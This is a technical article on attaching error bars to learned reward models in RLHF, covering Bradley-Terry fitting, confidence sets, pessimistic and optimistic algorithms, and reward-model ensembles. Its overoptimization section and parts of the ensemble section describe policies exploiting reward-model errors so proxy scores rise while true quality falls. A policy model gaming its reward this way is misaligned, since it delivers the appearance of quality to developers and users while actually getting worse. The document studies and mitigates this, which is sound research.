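# Reward-model ensembles and epistemic networks as practical substitutes for theoretical confidence sets

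## Learned rewards, their errors and why algorithms need error bars

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train a large language model to give responses that people like. Raters read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a neural network that scores a response to a prompt. An optimization algorithm then changes the language model, called the policy in this role, so that its responses score higher.

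Raters see a tiny fraction of what a language model can write, so every score from a reward model is an estimate, close for some responses and far off for others. Reward-model ensembles, epistemic neural networks and Laplace approximations all attach an error bar to that estimate. Theorists who prove that learning from comparisons works use something stricter, a confidence set, which is a set of reward functions, computed from the data, that contains the true one with a stated probability. Nobody can compute such a set for a language model, so practitioners use the error bars instead.

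### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Write x for a prompt, y and y' for two responses to it, and r(x,y) for the score of the first. Nearly all of this work starts from a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for the analysis of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater picks y over y' as

P(y beats y' | x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The difference in rewards is the log odds that a rater picks y over y', and the logistic function σ converts it to a probability. If r(x,y) = 2.0 and r(x,y') = 0.9, the difference is 1.1 and σ(1.1) is about 0.75, so about three raters in four should pick y.

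Training looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. With y⁺ for the response that the rater picked and y⁻ for the other, the log-likelihood is

Σ log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)),

summed over all comparisons. In the example a rater who picks y contributes log 0.75 = −0.29, and a rater who picks y' contributes log 0.25 = −1.39. The slope of this function shows what training does with each choice. A vote for y pushes the difference up with a force of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and a vote for y' pushes it down with a force of 0.75. The two balance exactly when three quarters of the votes go to y, so with enough votes on a pair the fitted difference settles at the log odds of the observed split.

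Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this recipe for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that made the method widely known. They replaced a language model's last layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number. Their labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Pairs from one ranking are strongly correlated, so when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as separate observations, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by processing each prompt's pairs together. The correlation also affects error bars, because a formula that treats the 36 pairs as independent will give an interval that is too narrow.

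The likelihood contains only differences between responses to the same prompt. Add any number b(x) to every reward for prompt x and it cancels:

(r(x,y) + b(x)) − (r(x,y') + b(x)) = r(x,y) − r(x,y').

Scores of 102.0 and 100.9 for two responses to the same prompt fit the comparison data exactly as well as 2.0 and 0.9. Such comparisons therefore cannot establish how good a response is in absolute terms, or whether it is better than a response to a different prompt. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that responses written by their labelers averaged zero. This fixes one constant for the whole model, but the constant for each prompt still depends on what the network happened to learn.

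An error bar on a single reward can be misleading, because two reward models can differ by five points on every response to a prompt and still agree about every comparison. A naive measure of their disagreement would be large even though the difference doesn't affect which response is preferred. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that come with error bars, describes correcting for this as an often overlooked practical step, and adds a term to the training loss that pulls rewards toward zero. Putting the error bar on the difference between two responses' rewards avoids the problem altogether.

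### Two ways of using the reward

The simpler use leaves the language model unchanged. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. A larger n optimizes the score more strongly. Researchers usually measure the strength of optimization by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution of responses and the old one, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more. For best-of-n, they use the formula log n − (n−1)/n, which gives about 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

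Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy generates responses, a second network predicts the policy's expected reward, and the algorithm makes responses that score above the prediction more likely, in many small steps. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no second network and instead compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, so the constant b(x) cancels here as well.

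Both algorithms usually run with a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model, normally the language model as it stood before this stage. The policy then maximizes

r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability, and β sets the size of the charge. The best possible policy under this objective is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β): the reference model, reweighted toward high scores, and reweighted more sharply as β shrinks. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the responses close to those that the reward model saw in training. The second reason is already a crude form of caution about error, with distance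 from the reference model as a proxy for ignorance.

### Overoptimization and the gold reward model

Overoptimization occurs when a policy is optimized so heavily against a learned reward that the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarization policies against one reward model with different values of β and asked labelers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, labelers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with human judgment. The researchers pointed to the reward model's limited capacity and the small, narrow set of comparisons it was trained on.

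Human judgments are too expensive for measuring such curves in detail. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaces the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which defines the true reward. The gold model labels 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, train on 90% of them, with the rest held out for testing. The researchers then optimize a policy against a proxy and measure the policy's gold score at every stage, without human labeling. Most later experiments on the subject copy this design.

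The average gold score rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The curve was d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and found that it still held at n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A KL penalty acted much like early stopping and gave no better gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result may depend on their training settings.

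One of their prompts, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates the mechanism. The best of ten responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of a hundred was a remark about tornadoes, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. At n = 30,000 the winner was a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge. Results on single prompts do not follow the smooth average. The gold model stands for the truth in the experiment, but it does not seem to be an especially good judge of responses.

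Part of the damage comes from selecting responses by a noisy score. Suppose each score is the true reward plus independent noise, both Gaussian with mean zero. Among responses with score s, the average true reward is then s · V/(V + N), where V is the variance of the true reward and N that of the noise. If V and N are equal, the average true reward rises by half as much as the score. Because it still rises, this kind of noise cannot cause the fall in true reward. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to responses unlike anything in the training data, where a pattern that held among ordinary answers, such as longer answers being better, no longer holds.

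An error bar with the same width for every response is one more constant b(x), so subtracting it changes no ranking. To prevent overoptimization, the width must be larger for responses whose scores are too high. The KL penalty cannot make this distinction precisely. As Gao and colleagues noted, some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting either reward, while small, targeted changes can alter behavior substantially.

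Later versions of the experiment were closer to practice. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt it with open models and flipped a quarter of the labels, since human annotators typically agree only 60 to 75% of the time. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, though for the smallest proxies log M fits about equally well. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. The paper's theory, which treats rewards as independent Gaussian draws, implies that the KL divergence a policy can safely reach grows with log M. More data therefore allows more optimization, but the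 gains are slow, so there is still much to gain from error bars.

All of these experiments share a limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledged. The gold and proxy models may make similar mistakes, and the set-up leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what people want. Checking whether an error bar contains the gold reward is therefore an easier test than checking whether it contains the human reward.

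### Divided raters and missing data

A reward model may give two responses equal chances of being preferred either because raters are evenly divided or because it has no relevant training data. Suppose a thousand raters have compared a rhymed poem with an unrhymed one and split 500 to 500. The difference in reward is then close to zero, give or take about 0.12, and the next thousand votes should also split roughly evenly. Now suppose the two responses answer a question about Welsh inheritance law, and the training data contain nothing like them. The fitted difference is again near zero, but the true difference could as easily be +3 or −3, meaning that 95% of raters prefer the first answer or that 95% prefer the second.

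Randomness in human choices that remains however much data one gathers is aleatoric uncertainty. Uncertainty about the reward function that more data would remove is epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ* gives the standard decomposition. Let Y be 1 if the rater picks the first response and 0 otherwise, and let θ be the unknown parameters of the reward function. Then

Var(Y) = Var_θ(E[Y | θ]) + E_θ(Var[Y | θ]),

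with the epistemic part first and the aleatoric part second. For the poems (ignoring the small remaining error) the probability is 0.5 under every plausible θ, so the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. For the legal answers, take 0.95 and 0.05 as equally plausible. The epistemic part is 0.45² = 0.2025 and the aleatoric part is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Both totals are 0.25. The predicted probability alone cannot separate the two cases, which is why some extra machinery is necessary at all.

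A reward model's test accuracy is an average over ordinary responses, so it does not show how accurate the model is on the unusual responses that optimization pushes the policy toward. In the InstructGPT project, reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6% accuracy. Labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a person's choices about as well as another person would.

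### Optimism and pessimism

An algorithm can use epistemic uncertainty in two opposite ways. Let u be the width of the error bar before scaling and c the coefficient that multiplies it, so that the plausible rewards run from r − c·u to r + c·u. Take three responses to one prompt, with made-up rewards measured against a fixed fourth response so that the free constant plays no part:

| Response | Estimated reward r | c·u | Lowest plausible | Highest plausible |
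|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| B | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| C | 1.6 | 2.6 | −1.0 | 4.2 |

An algorithm that ignores the error bars picks B. Pessimism means choosing the policy whose lowest plausible reward is highest, which here is A. It suits a fixed dataset, where no new comparisons will correct a mistake. As Aouad and colleagues recount, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao showed in 2023 that a policy trained on the plain maximum-likelihood reward can fail where a pessimistic version succeeds, provided that the comparisons cover the right responses. Optimism means choosing the policy with the highest plausible reward, which is C. It suits a developer who can still ask raters for more comparisons. Either C turns out to be excellent, or the new comparisons shrink its error bar and the algorithm stops choosing it.

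Both rules depend on the interval containing the true reward. If the reward model overrates B and the error bar on B is narrow, the pessimistic rule will pick B. If the error bar on a superb response is too narrow, the optimistic rule may never try it. A confidence set comes with a proof that such failures are rare. An ensemble's spread takes a few extra training runs to compute, and the question is whether it is an adequate substitute without such a proof.

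## What a confidence set must provide for the guarantees to hold

A confidence set must contain the true reward and be narrow in certain places. Proofs use little else about it, so an ensemble's spread could in principle replace it by providing the same properties.

### The ellipsoid for linear rewards

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) constructs the set for rewards that are linear in known features. A function φ turns a prompt x and response y into a vector of d numbers, and the reward is r(x,y) = θ·φ(x,y), where θ holds d unknown weights. In a language model, φ is usually the network without its last layer. The analysis treats φ as frozen, although InstructGPT trained it further. Feature vectors have norm at most L and weight vectors have norm at most B, so every reward lies between −LB and LB.

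Let z₁, …, z_M be the feature differences φ(x,y) − φ(x,y') in the M comparisons. The matrix

S = (z₁z₁ᵀ + … + z_M z_Mᵀ)/M

records how much the compared responses differed in each direction of feature space. Adding a small multiple of the identity gives W = S + ηI, which is always invertible. The confidence set is an ellipsoid around the maximum-likelihood weights θ̂. It contains every permitted θ with

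√((θ − θ̂)ᵀ W (θ − θ̂)) ≤ c, where c = C · √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²M) + ηB²).

Here δ is the probability that the set misses the true weights, C is a constant, and γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)). For any feature difference z, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then keeps every θ in the set within c·u(z) of the fitted value:

|θ·z − θ̂·z| ≤ c·u(z), where u(z) = √(zᵀ W⁻¹ z).

So the ellipsoid supplies both parts of the error bar. The matrix sets the width u, and the radius is the coefficient c.

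Suppose that in 96 of 100 comparisons the responses differ by one unit of the first feature only, and in the other four by one unit of the second only. With η near zero, u is 1.02 for a unit of the first feature and 5 for a unit of the second. The radius falls as 1/√M, so each feature's error bar c·u is proportional to one over the square root of the number of comparisons in which that feature differs, which is 1/√96 for the first and 1/√4 for the second.

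The radius depends on the curvature of the log-likelihood and the noise in the votes. Let D be the distance from θ̂ to the true weights, measured as above. Curvature lowers the average log-likelihood by at least roughly γD² over that distance, because γ is the curvature for the most lopsided pair, where rewards differ by 2LB. Noise can raise it by at most about D·√((d + log(1/δ))/M), except with probability δ. Since θ̂ has the highest likelihood, the increase from noise must at least offset the decrease from curvature, so D is at most about √((d + log(1/δ))/M)/γ. The radius grows exponentially with the range of rewards because near-unanimous votes provide little information about the size of a gap.

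The published constants do not all agree. The lemma that states the radius defines γ with LB, where the formula above has 2LB. The lemma's proof gives 2LB, which is correct because two rewards between −LB and LB can differ by 2LB. For LB = 3 and small η, the correction makes the radius 18 times larger. The proof also loses a factor of ½ from the curvature, which C can absorb, and the paper's theorem on pessimism has C where its proof gives 2C. These discrepancies do not change how the bound scales with d or M. But Zhu and colleagues never give a value for C, so the formula gives a rate but not a numerical error bar.

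The same formula applies to InstructGPT, which splits each ranking into pairs. M is then the number of rankings, so the formula does not treat correlated pairs from the same ranking as independent.

Because z is a difference, the free constant in the reward cancels. Zhu and colleagues consider two responses with features (1,1) and (1,0). Comparing them gives no information about the weight on the first feature, so the width for either reward alone grows without limit as η goes to zero, while the width for their difference is at most 1. They therefore subtract a reference vector from all the features, and recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

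### Likelihood sets for other reward functions

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do not assume that the reward is linear. They start from any class of candidate reward functions and keep every candidate whose log-likelihood is within a slack ζ of the highest in the class.

Markov's inequality shows how large ζ must be. Suppose a class has N candidates, one of them true. For any false candidate, the ratio of its likelihood to the true one's has an expected value of 1. The ratio therefore exceeds N/δ with probability at most δ/N. Summing over the candidates, the probability that any false candidate's log-likelihood exceeds the true one's by more than log(N/δ) is at most δ. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, ζ = 17 is enough.

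A candidate that puts the chance of a vote at 0.25 when the true chance is 0.75 loses an average of 0.55 in log-likelihood per comparison, so about 31 such comparisons will remove it. A candidate that is wrong only about Welsh inheritance law, which the data don't cover, stays in the set forever.

For infinite classes, Zhan and colleagues replace N with the bracketing number, which is the number of pairs of lower and upper bounds needed to enclose every candidate's predicted probabilities to within 1/M. For linear rewards, its logarithm is roughly d, up to a logarithmic factor, so the result agrees with the one for the ellipsoid.

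Each candidate in this set has a bounded average squared error on reward differences over pairs like those in the data. A policy may produce quite different responses, so the paper introduces a concentrability coefficient K. This is the largest ratio, over all candidates, of the average error on the target policy's responses to the root-mean-square error on the data. K can be infinite if the data contain nothing like the target policy's responses.

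Both constructions assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model or something like it, and that the true reward belongs to the reward class. Neural networks add further problems. When Zhu and colleagues extended the ellipsoid to nonlinear reward functions, the radius gained a term that does not vanish as the number of comparisons grows, and they left removing it as an open problem. The likelihood set has no such term, but finding the policy with the best worst case over it is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest a version that can be implemented with neural networks, in which a second network is trained to find an unfavourable reward, with a penalty for fitting the data badly. The theorem does not give a value for the penalty's weight, so the user has to choose one.

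### The pessimism guarantee

Let J(π) be the true average reward of policy π, measured relative to a fixed reference policy, and let Ĵ(π) be the estimate from the fitted reward. Suppose that for every policy at once

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ c·u(π).

Let π̂ be the policy that maximizes Ĵ(π) − c·u(π), and π* a good policy to compare it with. Then

J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − c·u(π̂), since the error bar at π̂ is valid,
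≥ Ĵ(π*) − c·u(π*), since π̂ maximizes Ĵ(π) − c·u(π),
≥ J(π*) − 2c·u(π*), since the error bar at π* is valid.

So the loss J(π*) − J(π̂) is at most 2c·u(π*).

The width at π̂ no longer appears in the bound. A poorly understood policy is chosen only if its lowest plausible value exceeds that of π*, and its true value is no lower than its lowest plausible value. Uncertainty about bad policies therefore does no harm, however large it is. The bound depends on how precisely the data determine the value of π*. An algorithm that simply maximizes Ĵ lacks this protection. The same steps bound its loss by c·u(π*) plus c times the width at the policy it chooses, and it tends to choose poorly understood policies.

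Zhu and colleagues built an example in which this is decisive. Four responses have features (1,1), (1,0), (0,0) and (0,1), and the true weights are −1 and 0.1, so the true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. The data compare the first two responses M − 1 times, and the second with the third once. With probability 0.27, that single comparison favors the second response, which is worse. The fitted weight on the first feature is then positive, and the plain algorithm picks one of the two worst responses, losing at least 1.0. More comparisons of the first pair do not help, and Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is above 0.1 at any sample size.

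The pessimistic algorithm chooses the fourth response, which appears in no comparison. The fourth differs from the third in the same way the first differs from the second, and the data measure that difference M − 1 times. The error bar on the fourth response shrinks as 1/√M, while those on the first two never shrink. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the pessimistic policy's loss fell toward zero, but the plain policy's did not. A matching lower bound in the paper shows that no algorithm can improve on the pessimistic rate by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same width at the best policy.

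For the likelihood set, Zhan and colleagues get a bound of the same form, in which the loss is at most a constant times (K/γ)·√(log(N/δ)/M), where N is now the bracketing number and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible reward differences. The proof also shows that the pessimistic policy is at least as good as the reference policy whenever the set is valid, because the reference's value relative to itself is zero with no uncertainty, so u(reference) = 0. If the reference policy generated the responses in the dataset, a valid set therefore ensures that the new policy is no worse than the old one.

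The three lines do not depend on how the width is computed. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) defines an uncertainty quantifier as any function that bounds the estimation error with a stated probability. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents an algorithm that also chooses which comparisons to request, and proves that its uncertainty-penalized objective lies below the true value. An ensemble's standard deviation multiplied by c would also be an uncertainty quantifier if someone could show that it bounds the error.

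Practitioners usually subtract a penalty from each response's reward and then average over responses. In the linear case, the theoretical penalty u(π) is instead the width of the policy's average feature difference from the reference, where errors on different responses can partly cancel. Averaging the per-response widths never gives a smaller penalty, so the usual practice is valid whenever the theoretical version is, but it can be more cautious.

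### The optimism guarantee

Now let the developer collect a new comparison in every round. In round t the algorithm chooses the response a_t that maximizes r̂_t + c·u_t, where r̂_t and u_t come from the data so far and all rewards are relative to a fixed reference response. Write a* for the best response. If the error bars are valid, then

r(a*) ≤ r̂_t(a*) + c·u_t(a*) ≤ r̂_t(a_t) + c·u_t(a_t) ≤ r(a_t) + 2c·u_t(a_t).

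The regret of a round is the reward lost by not choosing the best response, r(a*) − r(a_t), and it is at most 2c·u_t(a_t). The width in this bound is that of the chosen response, which is the one the next comparison will test. Regret can therefore be large only when the comparison can also provide a lot of information.

The total regret is then at most 2c times the sum of the widths at the chosen responses, so the bound depends on how fast the widths shrink. Suppose there are k responses, and u = 1/√m for a response in its m-th comparison. A response chosen m times contributes 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√m, which is less than 2√m, and over T rounds the widths add up to at most 2√(kT). Average regret per round is therefore at most 4c·√(k/T). In the linear model, the number of features d replaces k, up to logarithmic factors, because comparing one pair also narrows the error bars on similar pairs.

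For general classes, the corresponding quantity is the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy (2013) introduced in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* to measure how much the reward of one action depends on the rewards of others. *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) defines the width for a pair as the largest disagreement about it between any two functions in the confidence set. An ensemble similarly measures disagreement, but only among the handful of functions that training happened to produce.

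A developer can also combine the two rules. *OPRIDE* (2026), an algorithm that labels pairs from an existing dataset, uses pessimistic values to shortlist policies, then requests a comparison between the two whose values are most uncertain. The preference term in its error bound grows with the eluder dimension and shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of queries.

### What the proofs require

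Both derivations apply the error bar to a response or policy that the algorithm selected using the estimates, so the error bars must hold for all candidates at once. If each of 1,000 responses has its own 95% interval, about 50 true rewards will fall outside their intervals, and a search for the highest score tends to select responses whose rewards are overestimated. One remedy is to divide the permitted failure probability among the candidates. In an example with a finite list of actions, *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* does this with a multiplier of √(2 log(2A/δ)) for A actions. When δ = 0.05, the multiplier rises only from 2.7 for one action to 4.6 for a thousand. The ellipsoid needs no such division because a single statement about θ covers every possible response, though the width of the resulting error bars depends on d.

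Algorithms that choose their own comparisons also need confidence sets that remain valid under adaptive data collection. Suppose a good response loses its first few comparisons by bad luck and the algorithm stops comparing it. Its estimate stays too low, whereas a response that wins early by luck is compared again, which corrects its estimate. The votes no longer behave like an independent sample. For online learning, Zhu and colleagues suggest combining their ellipsoid with earlier results on linear bandits, the standard model of repeated choice with linear rewards. Their own lemma would not be enough, because its proof assumes that the compared pairs are fixed and the votes are independent.

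Proofs for adaptive data rely on a weaker property, that the noise in each vote has mean zero given everything that came before. They also need the set to be valid in every round. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026), for example, defines its good event as the true function lying in the intersection of the sets from all T rounds. Allowing a failure probability of δ/T per round achieves this, and it increases the radius only slightly because the radius depends on δ through a logarithm.

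Finally, the widths must shrink where there are data, and the data must cover the cases the guarantee depends on. With a fixed dataset, this second condition can fail in a way that no statistical method can repair. Zhan and colleagues give an example with two successive choices, each between options a and b. The data contain only the sequences a-then-b and b-then-a, and raters find them equally good. This fits two explanations, one in which each a is worth 1 and each b is worth 0, and one in which the values are reversed. Both give each observed sequence a total of 1, but the best sequence is a-then-a under the first and b-then-b under the second. Although the data include both options at both steps, the losses of any policy an algorithm returns add up to 2 across the two explanations. Raters of language models also judge whole responses, so having every part of a good answer somewhere in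 the data is not enough.

### Sets that are too small or too large

When the set is too small, the estimate at π̂ can exceed the true value by c·u(π̂) + e, where e > 0. The original pessimism guarantee then fails, because the first line of the derivation is off by e and the final bound becomes 2c·u(π*) + e. An occasional small e would be tolerable, but the optimizer searches for policies with high estimates and narrow error bars, so it tends to find one where e is large.

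With optimism, an error bar that is too small can do permanent damage. Suppose the best response is worth 1.0 and a well-tested alternative is worth 0.6. After some unlucky votes, the best response has an estimate of 0.2. If c·u is 0.3, its highest plausible reward is 0.5, which is below 0.6, so the algorithm never tries it again. The algorithm then loses 0.4 in every round, or 4,000 over 10,000 rounds. A valid error bar would have been at least 0.8, so the algorithm would have tried the response again and further votes would have corrected the estimate.

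Validity alone is easy to achieve, since an interval from minus infinity to infinity always contains the true reward. The bound 2c·u(π*) grows in proportion to c, and a large enough c also changes the decision. The three responses A, B and C from the earlier table have estimated rewards of 2.0, 2.4 and 1.6 and error bars of 0.3, 1.5 and 2.6. If c is ten times as large, their lowest plausible rewards are −1.0, −12.6 and −24.4, all below the reference response's reward of exactly zero. An overcautious algorithm therefore returns the reference, which keeps the guarantee of doing no worse than the reference but gains nothing from the comparisons. An optimistic algorithm with too large a c would keep choosing whatever has the widest error bar, long after the data had shown which responses are poor.

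### Thompson sampling and Bayesian guarantees

Thompson sampling does not require choosing c. It starts with a prior distribution over reward functions, updates it to a posterior after each observation, draws one function from the posterior, and acts as if that function were true. Russo and Van Roy proved that the guarantees of optimistic algorithms also hold for Thompson sampling.

If the prior and the updating are correct, then given the data so far, the function that the algorithm draws has the same distribution as the true one. The chosen action a_t therefore has the same distribution as the best action a*. Now take any upper limit U_t computed from the data. Its expected value is the same at both actions, so the expected regret of a round equals

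E[r(a*) − U_t(a*)] + E[U_t(a_t) − r(a_t)].

When U_t is a valid upper limit, the first term is at most zero and the second is at most twice the error bar at the chosen action. This gives the same bound as the optimism proof, even though Thompson sampling never computes U_t. Its bound therefore holds for the best confidence set that anyone could have used in the proof, whereas the bound for an optimistic algorithm depends on the set its designer built.

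A Bayesian guarantee is weaker than a frequentist one. A frequentist guarantee holds for each possible true reward, with the probability taken over the data, whereas a Bayesian guarantee holds on average over rewards drawn from the prior. The regret may therefore be large for reward functions to which the prior assigns low probability. Markov's inequality limits how probable a large regret is under the prior. If the average regret is 100, for example, the prior probability of a regret above 1,000 is at most 10%. But a single population of raters has one true reward, so the average is reassuring only to the extent that the prior is sensible.

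Russo and Van Roy also showed that using the wrong prior multiplies average regret by at most the largest ratio of the correct prior density to the density used. This ratio is infinite if the prior gives no weight to some reward functions that could be true. Smaller errors multiply across dimensions. If a prior treats 100 weights as independent and its density is too low by a factor of 1.1 for each, the combined ratio is about 14,000.

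This bound still assumes exact posterior updating. A neural network's exact posterior cannot be computed in practice, and the argument that a_t and a* have the same distribution fails when the draws come from an approximation. Thompson sampling also relies on later observations to correct a draw that overrates a response. A fixed dataset provides no later observations, so preventing overoptimization still requires some explicit form of caution.

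## Reward-model ensembles and what their spread measures

The most common replacement for a confidence set is an ensemble. A developer trains several reward models, changes something between the training runs, and treats disagreement among the models as a sign that the data do not settle the reward. Let r₁, …, r_K be the members' scores for one response, where K now stands for the number of members. The estimated reward and its width are

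r = (r₁ + … + r_K)/K and u = √(Σ(r_k − r)²/(K − 1)).

Some papers divide by K instead of K − 1, which makes the variance u² 20% smaller when K = 5. The meaning of u depends on what the developer changed between runs, although the formula stays the same.

### Ways of building the members

| What varies | What the members share | Training cost | Cost of scoring a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | Architecture, text corpus, comparisons | K pretraining runs and K fine-tuning runs | K full models in memory, K forward passes |
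| Fine-tuning seed | Pretrained starting weights, comparisons | K fine-tuning runs | K full models in memory, K forward passes |
| Resampled comparisons | Pretrained starting weights | K fine-tuning runs | K full models in memory, K forward passes |
| Low-rank adapter | Frozen pretrained weights, comparisons | K lighter fine-tuning runs | One model plus K adapters, K forward passes |
| Head | The whole backbone, comparisons | One backbone, K small networks | One forward pass plus K heads |
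| Dropout mask | All weights, comparisons | One fine-tuning run | One forward pass plus K output layers, if the mask comes last |

Few developers can afford to vary the pretraining seed. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The seed determined each model's initial weights and the text it was trained on, since no run covered the whole corpus.

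Coste and colleagues started every ensemble member from the same pretrained model. The random seeds changed only the initial weights of the scalar head and the order of the comparisons. This avoids repeated pretraining, but every member still takes up memory. At two bytes per parameter, five reward models of 7 billion parameters take up 70 gigabytes, and during PPO all five must score every response.

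Bootstrapping also varies the training data. Each member trains on M comparisons drawn with replacement from the original M, so it sees about 63% of the distinct comparisons, some more than once. Coste and colleagues decided against using less data per member because it raises validation loss. If the comparisons come from rankings, the developer should resample whole prompts to keep correlated pairs together.

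Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and trains two thin matrices for each selected weight matrix, adding their product to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 parameters, or 0.8% of the original number. *RewardUQ* used eight adapters of that rank. Adapters save memory but not scoring time, because each one changes the computation throughout the network.

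Giving ensemble members separate heads on a shared backbone takes less memory and training than using separate full models. *RewardUQ* attached 20 heads to a frozen backbone, each a two-layer network with 128 units per layer. With a feature vector of 4,096 numbers, each head has just over half a million weights, so all 20 add only about 11 million. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) used three linear heads and trained the shared backbone along with them. One pass over the preference data was enough, whereas each of the three full models in the ensemble used for comparison took three passes. Linear heads may give weaker protection against policies that exploit reward errors. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on merging reward models, cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles were more effective against such policies.

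A weakness of linear heads on a frozen backbone is that long training on the same data tends to bring them all to the same predictions wherever the comparisons provide information. This happens because their log-likelihood is concave, with no separate local peaks. Without weight decay, differences in the initial weights survive only in directions of feature space where no compared responses differed, and the spread there depends on the scale of the initial weights. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps each head near its own random starting point, which preserves some of the differences.

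Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. A dropout layer switches off each feature with probability p, and K random masks give K scores. *RewardUQ* placed this layer just before the output of a language model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and the reward is then β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] plus a constant for each prompt. For a simple linear output with features h_i and weights w_i, where the layer rescales the surviving features to keep the average unchanged, the variance of the score is

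p/(1 − p) · Σ w_i²h_i².

This formula does not include the number of comparisons, so more data can narrow the width only by changing the fitted weights or features. The developer can make the width as large or small as desired by changing p.

### The free constant in each member's scores

Because comparisons determine only differences between rewards for the same prompt, each member ends up with its own arbitrary constant for each prompt. Suppose three members score two responses:

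| Member | y | y' | Difference y' − y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Third | −5 | −4 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 5 | 0 |

All three members give y' a 73% chance of being preferred, yet each response has a width of 5.

These constants also make real disagreement harder to detect. Suppose the members' real disagreement about a third response has a standard deviation of 2 and is uncorrelated with their constants. The width for that response is √(25 + 4) = 5.4, barely more than the 5 for a response on which they differ only by their constants. A penalty on the variance would preserve the difference between 29 and 25 on average, but not reliably in a small ensemble. With five members, chance correlation between the constants and the real disagreements typically moves the variance by about 10, much more than the difference of 4.

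Taking the lowest score in the ensemble, another common form of caution, doesn't work either. In the table the third member supplies the minimum for both responses, so the supposedly cautious score is just the score of one reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues made the same objection to the minimum and the median, and introduced a remedy that *RewardUQ* also adopted. It adds

g · (r(x,y⁺) + r(x,y⁻))²

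to each member's training loss, where g is a small positive number. For the second member, adding a constant b to both scores changes the sum from 11 to 11 + 2b, which is zero when b = −5.5. The scores become −0.5 and 0.5. The other two members arrive at the same scores, and the standard deviations fall to zero. (Eisenstein and colleagues' printed formula adds the term to a log-likelihood that training maximizes, which would push the rewards away from zero; the sign should be negative.)

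Centring acts directly only on prompts in the training data, so the members' constants may diverge again on a new prompt. It can also counteract the information about quality in the comparisons. If one pair of responses to a prompt is excellent and another is poor, the excellent pair should score higher, but the centring term pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero. A small g limits this distortion.

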